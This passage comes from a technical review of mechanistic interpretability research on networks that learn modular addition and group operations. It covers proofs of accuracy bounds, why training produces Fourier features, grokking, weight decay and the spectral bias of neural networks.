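A wrong or partial explanation gives a weak bound because a proof, unlike an ordinary ablation, has to allow for the unexplained part of the network taking whatever values would lower accuracy most, even if that part is harmless in practice. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of equal length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely.

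When the team approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, they had to assume in the proof that the small errors combined as badly as possible. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Those transformers had no MLP layer, but networks that learn modular addition do much of their computation in one. Earlier studies checked that layer's outputs by running the network on every input, but did not explain how its neurons produce them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained this in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) for transformers with uniform attention, 512 neurons and a modulus of 59.

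Take one key frequency, with ω = 2πk/59. Up to scale, a neuron with phase φ receives the average of two waves:

½[cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)] = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron of this frequency, so we can set it aside, assuming for now that it is positive. The neuron applies ReLU to the rest and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight for each candidate c. That weight is close to cos(ωc + 2φ), where the phase is twice the incoming phase φ, as in the network He and colleagues studied. In the main network, the doubling held at frequency 12 with R² above 0.99.

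The phases lie fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ:

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ, for φ from −π to π

To evaluate it, write θ = ω(a + b)/2 + φ. The first factor becomes ReLU[cos θ] and the second becomes cos(2θ − ω(a + b − c)), which expands to

cos 2θ · cos(ω(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ · sin(ω(a + b − c))

The sine term contributes nothing, because ReLU[cos θ] has the same value at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. ReLU[cos θ] is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, and over that range the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ is 2/3. The neurons therefore produce (2/3)cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

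If cos(ω(a − b)/2) is negative, the sign inside ReLU flips. Shifting φ by half a turn restores the sign and shifts 2φ by a full turn, so the integral is unchanged. Multiplying by the factor's absolute value gives |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is the Pizza formula up to a constant.

### How good is the approximation?

A real network has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum of rectangles. Each neuron's phase determines the height of its rectangle, and the size of its weights determines the width. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 term integrates to zero, so they bound the error in the |x|/2 term.

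The curve being integrated never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, it differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. If the rectangle has width w and is centred on the phase, its area therefore differs from the true area by at most w²/2. Adding these error bounds takes one pass over the neurons, and the total bound holds for every a, b and c because the slope limit does.

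With N evenly spaced neurons, each width is 2π/N and the total is 2π²/N, so doubling the number of neurons halves the bound. Trained networks do worse because their phases are uneven and the rectangles are off-centre. The proof must also allow for outgoing phases that aren't exactly doubled. The table gives the errors in the main network as a share of the integral's average size:

| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
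|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved limit | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

Any limit below 100% is better than assuming that the neurons compute nothing useful, but these limits are more than ten times the actual errors. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too dense in one place and too sparse in the next, and Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to take that into account.

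They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights. Those 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the actual errors were small at 295 of them. At those 295 frequencies, the median upper bound on the integration error was 47% of the integral's average size.

This calculation doesn't yet give a bound on accuracy. It leaves out the x/2 half of ReLU, the neurons' constant terms and the signals that bypass the MLP, so it doesn't guarantee that the model gets any particular sum right.

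The x/2 half turned out to matter. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the main network's logits, while the Clock formula explained 98%. For the |x|/2 half alone, the figures were 99% and 85%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Through the x/2 half, this wave adds a multiple of

−cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)) = −½[cos(ω(2a − c)) + cos(ω(2b − c))]

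This term raises the logit of the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, where Pizza is weakest. It also lowers the logits of 2a and 2b, the wrong answers to which Pizza gives high logits. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, which removed the second wave and left nearly pure Pizza logits. This network reached 98% with fixed attention, so a good Clock fit is weak evidence that a network's attention multiplies waves.

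### A combined account of group networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* used the method to obtain accuracy bounds for networks that combine permutations of five objects. Its explanation starts from the fact that the representation matrices rearrange a fixed set of points. For three objects, the 2 × 2 matrices move each corner of the triangle to a corner. For five objects, the standard 4 × 4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

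Let b and b′ be two such points, and let ρ(x) be the matrix for the permutation x. The researchers found that, for inputs x and y and a candidate answer z, a neuron contributes

−bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

up to scale, where a is a fixed vector. The two earlier explanations each describe part of this. The weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because all permutations that move a point to the same place give the same value. Both teams had missed how the neurons fit together: they share the same a, and between them they cover every pair of points.

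This arrangement makes the network treat all inputs alike. Changing x or y only shuffles the points, so the same contributions come from different neurons and their total stays the same. The score of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z is the right answer.

The triangle gives a small example. If a has dot products of 1, 0 and −1 with the three corners, adding up all nine pairs of corners gives the right answer a score of 2, two wrong answers 0.5 each and the other three −1 each. These scores are the same for all 36 pairs of inputs, so one calculation checks them all.

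The number of pairs also helps explain which representations networks tend to learn. Permutations of five objects have two 4 × 4 representations. The standard one needs five points, and therefore 25 pairs, while the other needs ten points and 100 pairs. Networks learn the standard one much more often. The six-dimensional representation, which Chughtai and colleagues never saw a network learn, needs 20 points and 400 pairs, far more than the 128 neurons available.

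The program builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. A single run gives the margin by which this network's right answer beats every wrong one. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on every input pair for which the margin is larger than that limit, so the program counts those pairs.

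| Proof, for 100 trained networks | Mean proved accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| Combined explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Combined explanation, the 55 networks that match it | 91.7% | not given separately |

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The explanation based on matrix multiplication gave no useful bound because it didn't include how ReLU performs the multiplication.

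For most of the remaining networks, the bound was close to zero. On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the explanation. In some, *a* varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points were missing. All 100 had the properties described by the two earlier teams, so the failed proofs revealed gaps that those descriptions did not show. The explanation also failed for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

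### What a bound establishes

Proofs can distinguish between explanations that interventions can't. The same researchers repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. These networks can't use cosets, because the integers modulo a prime have no nontrivial subgroups under addition. The interventions still had effects in the same direction. Reversing the sign of one embedding reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both preserved it, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. The intervention results were therefore consistent with the coset explanation but gave it little support.

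A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful proof is for it, because someone has to translate the explanation into a program, and a poor translation may assume worse cases than necessary. The coset explanation's 0% result shows that this particular proof failed, although the neurons are in fact constant on cosets.

The program has to return a valid bound even if the explanation it receives is false, so the guarantee covers only the network's answers. Even a tight bound doesn't single out one explanation, because two idealised networks with different internal workings could both be close enough to the real one to prove the same accuracy. Similarly, for modular addition, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs three kinds of idealised network from cosine waves and square waves. It proves that all three almost surely reach perfect accuracy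 as the number of neurons grows, so we can't infer even the shape of the waves from high accuracy alone.

The guarantees also apply only to a finite, fully known set of inputs. For permutations of five objects, checking every input takes about two seconds, so the proof is useful only as a test of understanding. The researchers proved bounds on accuracy but could not obtain a meaningful bound on the loss, which also depends on the model's confidence.

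### Larger models

Exhaustive checking quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Gross told Filan that checking a model that finds the largest of four numbers takes about a minute and a half, but that doing the same for twenty numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. He saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs, but said that harmless noise was the biggest problem and that nonlinear layers were the hardest parts to compress.

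Writing each proof by hand is another bottleneck. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate it with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations at many layers with one short list of features. The proof starts from the output these features predict, then bounds how far the real activations can be from the crosscoder's description. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the most the layer can amplify a difference, then adds any new error. If each of ten layers could double a difference, an error in the first could grow about a thousandfold.

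On TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron. Penalising this overlap during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. The trade-off was similar in the Pythia family of language models. The method still can't give useful guarantees for large models.

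Other researchers have proved more limited results about larger models, but their methods don't prove how accurate a language model is. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study simpler networks trained to stand in for parts of a language model. They certify how far a stand-in can differ from the original anywhere in a region of internal states around a sentence and its paraphrases. They did this for models up to Gemma 2 2B, but only one layer at a time, because current verification software can't handle a full model. In GPT-2, the differences grew in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of its twenty most active features were guaranteed to stay among the top twenty under paraphrase. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches automatically for circuits with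 guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs, but is limited by the same software.

Another option is to give up the worst-case guarantee. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how a network's weights transform the whole distribution of inputs. For wide networks with random weights, this estimated the average loss more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. With an estimate, we no longer have to assume that harmless noise does the most damage possible. But random networks have not learned an algorithm, so this result doesn't yet test an explanation of a learned algorithm.

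## Why training produces Fourier features

Networks that learn modular addition usually develop waves in their weights, but the task doesn't require them. A lookup table gives the same answers, and so do some small networks whose weights have no sparse spectrum. The simplest explanation is that waves suit the structure of the task. Some papers go further and prove that networks built from waves are the best by a certain measure, while others track the weights through training to find out why waves grow.

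### Modular addition as a convolution

The one-hot vector for a is a function f(t) that is 1 at position t = a and 0 elsewhere, and the vector for b is a function g(t) that is 1 only at t = b. The network has to produce the function that is 1 only at a + b. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution:

(f ∗ g)(t) = Σₛ f(t − s) · g(s), with all positions modulo p

Since g(s) is zero except at s = b, the sum reduces to f(t − b), which is 1 only when t = a + b.

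The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication. We can combine the cosine and sine sums for frequency k into one complex number, F(k) = Σₜ f(t)·e^(−iωₖt). For the two one-hot vectors, these numbers are e^(−iωₖa) and e^(−iωₖb). Their product is e^(−iωₖ(a + b)), which is the transform of the correct answer's one-hot vector. Each frequency therefore needs only one multiplication, and no frequency affects another.

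The Fourier basis is the only basis, up to rescaling, that diagonalises addition modulo p. Adding 1 to a number shifts its one-hot vector by one place, and this shift multiplies each of the p complex waves by a different constant. Because the constants differ, the waves and their multiples are the only vectors that the shift just rescales.

However, ordinary addition is a convolution too. If the inputs run from 0 to 56 and we place them on a circle of 113 positions, no sum wraps around, and the same derivation applies. A network might well learn ordinary addition more simply, by converting each one-hot vector back into a magnitude and adding the magnitudes. For modular addition, magnitudes alone aren't enough, because the network would also have to subtract p from every sum that reaches p. The convolution argument doesn't distinguish these two cases. It also doesn't involve training, so it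 can explain why waves are convenient but not why gradient descent finds them.

### Writing down the weights

Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* gives a formula for all the weights of a network that adds modulo p. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input. A neuron of frequency k has input weights cos(ωₖa + φ₁) and cos(ωₖb + φ₂), and output weights cos(ωₖc + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

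Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces several terms, including cos(ωₖ(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). When the output weights multiply this term, the phases cancel and ½cos(ωₖ(a + b − c)) appears. These cosine terms add up across neurons to a peak at the right answer. The other terms keep a phase, so they largely cancel across many neurons with random phases.

Gromov then trained networks on about half the addition table modulo 97. The trained weights came close to the formula, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ strongly concentrated around zero, and their phases cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases do. These networks grokked under plain gradient descent on squared error, with no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues, who used a different loss, found that their transformer never grokked without regularisation. So a penalty on the weights can help produce waves, but it isn't always necessary.

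### Waves give the largest margin

To explain why training produces Fourier features rather than another solution that works, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, compared all solutions by their margin. The margin at one input is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit, and the network's margin is the smallest value over all inputs. Larger weights give larger margins, so they compared networks whose weights have the same overall size, or norm. An earlier theorem connects margins to training: as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the margins of the networks that minimise the penalised loss approach the largest possible margin.

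Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, trained on the complete table. They proved that in every network with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency for its two sets of input weights and its output weights. In these networks, the phases also satisfy Gromov's condition, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

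The main step of the proof also explains why neurons specialise. Consider a neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w, and write û, v̂ and ŵ for their Fourier transforms. Averaged over all inputs and all wrong answers, its contribution to the margin is

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σₖ û(k) · v̂(k) · ŵ(−k)

over all frequencies except zero. Each term multiplies three amplitudes, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. Suppose a neuron divides its power equally between two frequencies. Each amplitude falls by a factor of √2, so each product falls to 0.35 of its previous value, and the two products together reach only 0.71. A neuron gets the most margin for its size by putting all its power into one frequency.

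The whole network still needs every frequency. The average above counts all wrong answers equally, but the true margin depends on the highest wrong logit. The two agree only if all wrong answers have the same logit, which requires equal contributions from all frequencies. The optimal network's logits therefore match a lookup table's, even though each neuron uses a single frequency.

This prediction fits some networks much better than others. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs do learn every frequency. Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses only five of the 56 frequencies, and the theorem doesn't cover attention or trainable embeddings.

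The theorem also requires an unusual measure of size, the L₂,₃ norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths. A neuron's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, so one neuron of length 2 can replace eight neurons of length 1. The cubes add up to 8 in both cases. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares, which gives 4 for the single neuron and 8 for the group, so it favours using fewer, larger neurons. In experiments modulo 71, quadratic networks trained with the L₂,₃ penalty had almost all of each neuron's power at one frequency, compared with about 90% for ReLU networks trained with an ordinary penalty.

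Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for some other groups, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. In these cases, a maximum-margin network uses all the nontrivial representations. For permutations of five objects, however, their result requires a width of 1,190 neurons, far more than the 128 in Chughtai and colleagues' networks.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers. Each neuron raises its input to the k-th power, the norm becomes L₂,ₖ₊₁, and the network needs at least 2^(2k − 2) · (p − 1) neurons. With two inputs, this is the earlier 4(p − 1), and every further input quadruples it. For p = 47:

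| Numbers to add | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the theorem | 184 | 736 | 2,944 | 11,776 |

These widths are enough for the proof, but smaller networks might also reach the largest margin. Li and colleagues trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers, using half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. Nearly every neuron learned a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly across the frequencies. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* had also extended Gromov's formula to sums of many terms and found similar weights in trained networks.

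### Learning one frequency at a time

Margin theorems describe where training would end if it reached the best possible solution. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the path that training takes from very small initial weights. In networks that start this way, the loss often stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly and then stays flat again.

They approximate this with a procedure that alternates between two steps. At first all neurons are dormant, with weights too small to affect the output noticeably. In the first step, each dormant neuron gradually turns so that its output would better match the remaining error. A very small neuron turns much faster than it grows, so its direction is nearly settled by the time it is large enough to affect the output and becomes active. In the second step, the active neurons together reduce the loss as far as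 they can, and the dormant ones begin to align with the error that is left.

To apply this to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues replaced the one-hot vector with an arbitrary list of p numbers. The input a is this list rotated by a places, and the network has to output the list rotated by a + b places. A dormant neuron's match with the error contains the same product of three Fourier amplitudes as the margin formula, multiplied by a factor that depends on how strong each frequency is in the list. The direction that best matches the error is therefore a pure wave at the strongest frequency. Six neurons of that frequency are enough to remove it from the error, and then the next strongest frequency takes its place.

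In one experiment with p = 20, the list combined waves of frequency 1, 3 and 5, with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. From these numbers, the theory predicts the loss on each plateau:

| Frequencies learned | none | 1 | 1 and 3 | 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6.56 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0 |

A network of 18 neurons learned the frequencies in this order, and a simulation of the two-step procedure closely matched its training. Frequencies with small coefficients also take much longer to appear. The theory's lower bound on the waiting time grows with the inverse cube of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient multiplies the bound by eight, all else equal.

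A one-hot vector contains all frequencies with equal strength, so the theory doesn't predict the order in which a network learns them on the standard task. The random initial weights probably determine which frequencies it learns, since the key frequencies vary between seeds.

### Competition inside a neuron

He and colleagues worked out how initial weights decide the outcome. A neuron with random weights starts as a mixture of all frequencies. For each frequency, let α be the size of the wave in its input weights and β the size of the wave in its output weights. If those waves have phases φ and ψ, then D = 2φ − ψ measures how badly they are aligned. While all the weights are small, the sizes change at these rates:

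α grows at the rate 2pαβ · cos D

β grows at the rate pα² · cos D

These equations involve no other frequency and no other neuron, so each frequency in each neuron grows separately. It grows faster when it is already large and when D is close to zero. If D is more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative and the waves shrink at first. The phases also shift, keeping α²β · sin D constant. As the waves grow, sin D shrinks and D approaches zero. The output phase therefore approaches twice the input phase, as it does in trained networks with shared input weights.

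This growth is faster than exponential, so it turns small differences in size into large ones. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron are both perfectly aligned, with α = √2 · β, a ratio that the equations preserve, and one starts 20% larger than the other. When the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown fourfold. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown less than sixfold, and the ratio between them is 21 to 1.

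He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency's chance of winning depends on its random starting point. They prove that when all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. The advantage of a larger initial size follows from the growth equations and also appears in their simulations.

A single neuron of this kind adds poorly. Its contribution to the logit of answer j includes the useful term cos(ω(x + y − j)), but also 2cos(ωj + 2φ) and cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ), which depend on the neuron's phase φ. Summing the contributions of many neurons with different phases, which He et al. compare to a majority vote, removes these two terms, apart from the false peaks at 2x and 2y.

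They tested this by building networks of 128 neurons for p = 23 and restricting either the frequencies or the phases:

| Restriction | Loss |
|---|---|
| One frequency | 1.64 |
| Two frequencies | 0.60 |
| Four frequencies | 0.029 |
| Eight frequencies | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All frequencies, phases within a fifth of a turn | 4.82 |
| All frequencies, phases within two fifths of a turn | 0.002 |
| All 11 frequencies and all phases | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

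A network that contains every frequency but has badly distributed phases does worse than a uniform guess among 23 answers, which has a loss of 3.14.

The growth equations assume squared activations, but most of the experiments used ReLU. To test whether this matters, He and colleagues replaced the activation function in a trained ReLU network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x and x³. So the trained network depends on the even part of ReLU, and x² is also even. He and colleagues also proved that training pushes ReLU neurons slightly towards multiples of their main frequency. The push towards the r-th multiple is weaker by a factor of about r², so a neuron stays close to a single wave.

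### Predicting the basis from the training data

He et al. started by writing the weights as waves because earlier studies had found waves. Wang, Yao et al. (2026) instead derived the waves from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. For each first input *a*, they made a *p* × *p* table of how often each second input occurs with each answer. In the complete addition table, *b* always occurs with *a* + *b*, so each *p* × *p* table is a matrix that shifts by *a* places, divided by *p*.

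While the weights are small, these tables determine the main part of the gradient. The Fourier waves are eigenvectors of every shift, so writing the weights in terms of these waves separates the equations into one independent set for each frequency, which produces the competition described above. The shifts that make the Fourier basis convenient in the convolution argument also control how the weights change during training.

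The method can predict a basis for other operations, too. Wang and colleagues applied it to the numbers from 0 to 63 under XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. The common eigenvectors of the XOR tables form the Hadamard basis, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. When they trained a network on XOR, many neurons concentrated on single Hadamard vectors, as predicted. The method only works when the tables share a full set of eigenvectors, and the tables for combining permutations don't.

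To test how well the equations predict individual neurons, they trained a network of 50 neurons on addition modulo 7 and ran the simplified equations from the same initial weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of them. However, this is a sample of only about 25 neurons, and guessing would be right a third of the time because there are only three possible frequencies when p = 7.

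Changing the activation function also tests the derivation, because the terms that produce waves come from the function's curvature at zero. Tanh has no curvature there, and networks that used it generalised poorly, while networks with squared activations generalised well. ReLU networks also generalised well, although the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them because ReLU has a corner at zero.

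The proofs cover narrower conditions than the experiments:

| | Main assumptions of the proof | Experiments beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | squared activation, full table, L₂,₃ norm, vanishing penalty | ReLU with an ordinary penalty |
| Li and colleagues | k-th power activation, full table, L₂,ₖ₊₁ norm, vanishing penalty | half the table, one-layer transformers |
| Kunin and colleagues | squared activation, squared error, full table, vanishing initial weights | none for modular addition |
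| He and colleagues | squared activation, full table, small initial weights with one frequency per neuron or all frequencies equally large | ReLU, ordinary random weights, 75% of the table |
| Wang and colleagues | smooth activation, small initial weights, full table | ReLU, 80% of the table with some wrong labels |

Kunin and colleagues' proof that their two-step procedure matches gradient descent is also limited to a much simpler type of linear network.

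### Weight decay and grokking

None of the theorems explains grokking, because they assume training on the full table, which leaves no unseen pairs. To study grokking, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 75% of the table modulo 23 with strong weight decay. They divide training into three stages, with somewhat different boundaries from the three phases that Nanda and colleagues measured in their transformer.

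In the first stage, training mainly reduces the loss, and the network memorises its training pairs. Test accuracy rises to around 70%, but only because the network uses the same weights for both inputs and so gives (x, y) and (y, x) the same answer. It gets a test pair right if the training set included the same numbers in reverse order, and fails on the rest. Each neuron already favours one frequency but has a lot of noise at the others.

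In the second stage, the weights keep growing, but weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss falls sharply. After about 10,000 steps, the training loss is so small that weight decay is the main force left. The weights shrink, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%. According to this account, the network forms a noisy version of the wave solution while memorising and later removes the noise, rather than replacing a memorised solution with an unrelated one.

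Wang and colleagues describe weight decay as a threshold that a wave must pass. Without weight decay, any aligned wave in their simplified equations would grow without limit in a finite time. With it, a wave survives only if it would have reached that point soon enough, and stronger weight decay shortens the time allowed. They trained networks of 2,000 neurons on arithmetic modulo 113, with random labels on 10% of the training examples. Without weight decay, a network fit every training example, including the wrong labels, and failed on the test pairs. With a small amount, it learned both the wrong labels and the general rule. With five times as much, it learned the rule and ignored the wrong labels, and with ten times as much, it learned nothing. During successful training, most neurons shrank to almost zero, and the few that grew each had one dominant frequency.

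### Training networks to favour waves

If networks generalise late because they take a long time to find and clean up a sparse set of waves, rewarding sparse waves should make training faster. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani added an L1 penalty on the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and output layers. Their models skipped the grokking delay and trained up to three times faster. Nanda and colleagues had found that an L1 penalty on the individual weights never led to grokking. A wave has few nonzero Fourier coefficients but many nonzero weights, so an L1 penalty can help or hinder depending on the basis in which it is applied.

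Dalal and colleagues also trained models on several operations at once. The models used the same frequencies for addition and subtraction. For addition and multiplication, they used different spectra but mixed them in the same embedding dimensions, which makes it harder to alter one operation without affecting the other. Applying the penalty to different groups of dimensions separated the two spectra.

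The faster training shows that sparse waves are a useful target, but it is only indirect evidence for the theories of ordinary training, because the penalty builds in the preference those theories try to explain. Changes to training that don't involve frequencies are a better test. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) forced all the internal vectors of a transformer to have length 1, so that it could store information only in their directions, and normalised the output weights, which limits the size of the logits. When the networks were trained on 30% of the table modulo 113, training and test accuracy rose together from the start for both addition and multiplication, and the networks still used Fourier features.

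In a separate experiment, Yildirim kept the usual vector lengths but fixed the attention weights to weight every position equally. This also removed the delay, and every run reached 100% test accuracy. Yildirim argues that the freedom to vary lengths and attention lets networks memorise, and associates the Pizza algorithm with that freedom. But Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm in a network with uniform attention, so a network probably doesn't need the Clock algorithm to avoid the delay.

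On permutations of five objects, the fixed-length design fit the training data perfectly but didn't generalise in any run within the training time, although ordinary networks can learn this task. Yildirim's explanation is that permutation networks rely on discrete cosets, which don't suit a smooth sphere. That can't be the whole reason, because the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation, written as lists of 16 numbers, all have the same length and would fit on a sphere.

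## Spectral bias: which frequencies networks learn first

The theories in the previous section explain how waves grow inside networks that add one-hot numbers. In a separate line of work that began in 2018, researchers study the order in which networks with ordinary real-valued inputs learn the frequencies of the target function. The networks usually learn low frequencies first, a tendency called spectral bias or the frequency principle.

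When a network computes a function f(x) of one real input x, the frequencies of f describe how quickly the output rises and falls as x changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call this the response frequency and distinguish it from frequency within an image, which measures how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel.

### The founding experiments

Two groups reported the effect independently in 2018. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons to fit a sum of ten sine waves, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The waves had frequencies 5, 10, …, 50 and random phases. They took the Fourier transform of the network's output every 100 steps during 80,000 steps of training. The network learned the low-frequency waves first and the high-frequency waves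 last.

In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. Fitting the fast waves first would then have reduced the error most, but the networks still learned the slow waves first. The researchers also randomly perturbed the weights of trained networks, and the fast waves deteriorated much more than the slow ones. They conclude that a fast wave needs many weights to be finely tuned to each other. In their theory, the size of a ReLU network's weights also limits how strong its high frequencies can be, and gradient descent can only increase those weights gradually.

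In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) used networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. They trained one to fit sin(x) + 2sin(3x) + 3sin(5x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 2. The network again fitted the three waves in order from slowest to fastest, although the fastest had the largest amplitude. They trained another on a rounded sine wave with random noise. Its error on points outside the training set fell and then rose. When that error was lowest, the network had fitted the main wave but little of the high-frequency noise. Spectral bias may therefore help explain why stopping training early often improves generalisation.

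Images have too many dimensions for a full Fourier transform of the function from pixels to labels, so Xu and colleagues (2019) measured frequencies only along the direction in which the images vary most. In a second method, they averaged each label over similar images to get a low-frequency part and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. On handwritten digits and small photographs, networks, including the large image network VGG16, fitted the low-frequency part faster.

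The low-to-high order comes from how networks train, and other methods can reverse it. When Xu and colleagues solved a differential equation with a network, the low frequencies converged first, whereas the high frequencies converged first with the Jacobi method, a conventional numerical technique. The size of the initial weights matters too. In the 2018 experiments, these weights usually had a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. With a standard deviation of 10, the order was hard to see, and the network overfitted because its output kept the rapid fluctuations it had started with.

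### The kernel explanation

The most common explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, whose eigenvectors Lin searched for waves in a modular-addition network. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, give the derivation for squared error. Let eᵢ be the network's output at training point xᵢ minus the target there. Gradient descent changes the weights by an amount proportional to −η Σⱼ eⱼ∇f(xⱼ), where η is the learning rate and ∇f(xⱼ) is the gradient of the output at xⱼ with respect to the weights. This also changes the output at every other point, so for small steps

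deᵢ/dt = −η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼeⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two inputs is large when weight changes that raise the output at one also raise it at the other. If K stays constant during training, the error along each of its eigenvectors evolves separately. After time t, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is exp(−ηλt) times its starting value.

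Two training points are enough to see why this favours slow variation. Suppose the points are close together, so their gradients are similar, and K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. One eigenvector is (1, 1), in which both errors are equal, and its eigenvalue is 1.9. The other is (1, −1), in which the errors are opposite, and its eigenvalue is 0.1. If the targets are 1 and 0, the initial outputs are both 0 and η = 1, training proceeds as follows:

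| Time | Error left in (1, 1) | Error left in (1, −1) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 82% | 0.58, 0.40 |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 37% | 0.82, 0.18 |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 5% | 0.98, 0.02 |

The network learns the average quickly but takes 19 times as long to learn the difference. When many points are evenly spaced on a circle and the kernel depends only on distance, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. If the kernel falls off smoothly with distance, low-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) reports that, for data spread evenly over a sphere, researchers have proved that the rates of learning fall polynomially as frequency rises, and that uneven data can make the decline worse.

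The explanation is exact only while the kernel K is constant. K is constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks with suitably scaled weights, and approximately constant early in training in many finite networks. Once the kernel changes, its eigenvalues and eigenvectors change too, and the simple exponential no longer applies. Jiang and colleagues describe convergence then as a largely open question.

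Other explanations don't need a constant kernel. For networks with one layer of tanh neurons, Xu and colleagues proved that when the weights are small, the lower of two unlearned frequencies almost always produces the larger gradient. This happens because tanh is smooth, so it has little power at high frequencies. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this link between smoothness and learning speed to deeper networks.

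### Low frequencies or the main modes of the data?

In the kernel equation, frequency affects learning speed only through the eigenvalue. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias in these general terms, using "low frequency" to mean an eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue. A different kernel could therefore change the order in which the network learns the waves.

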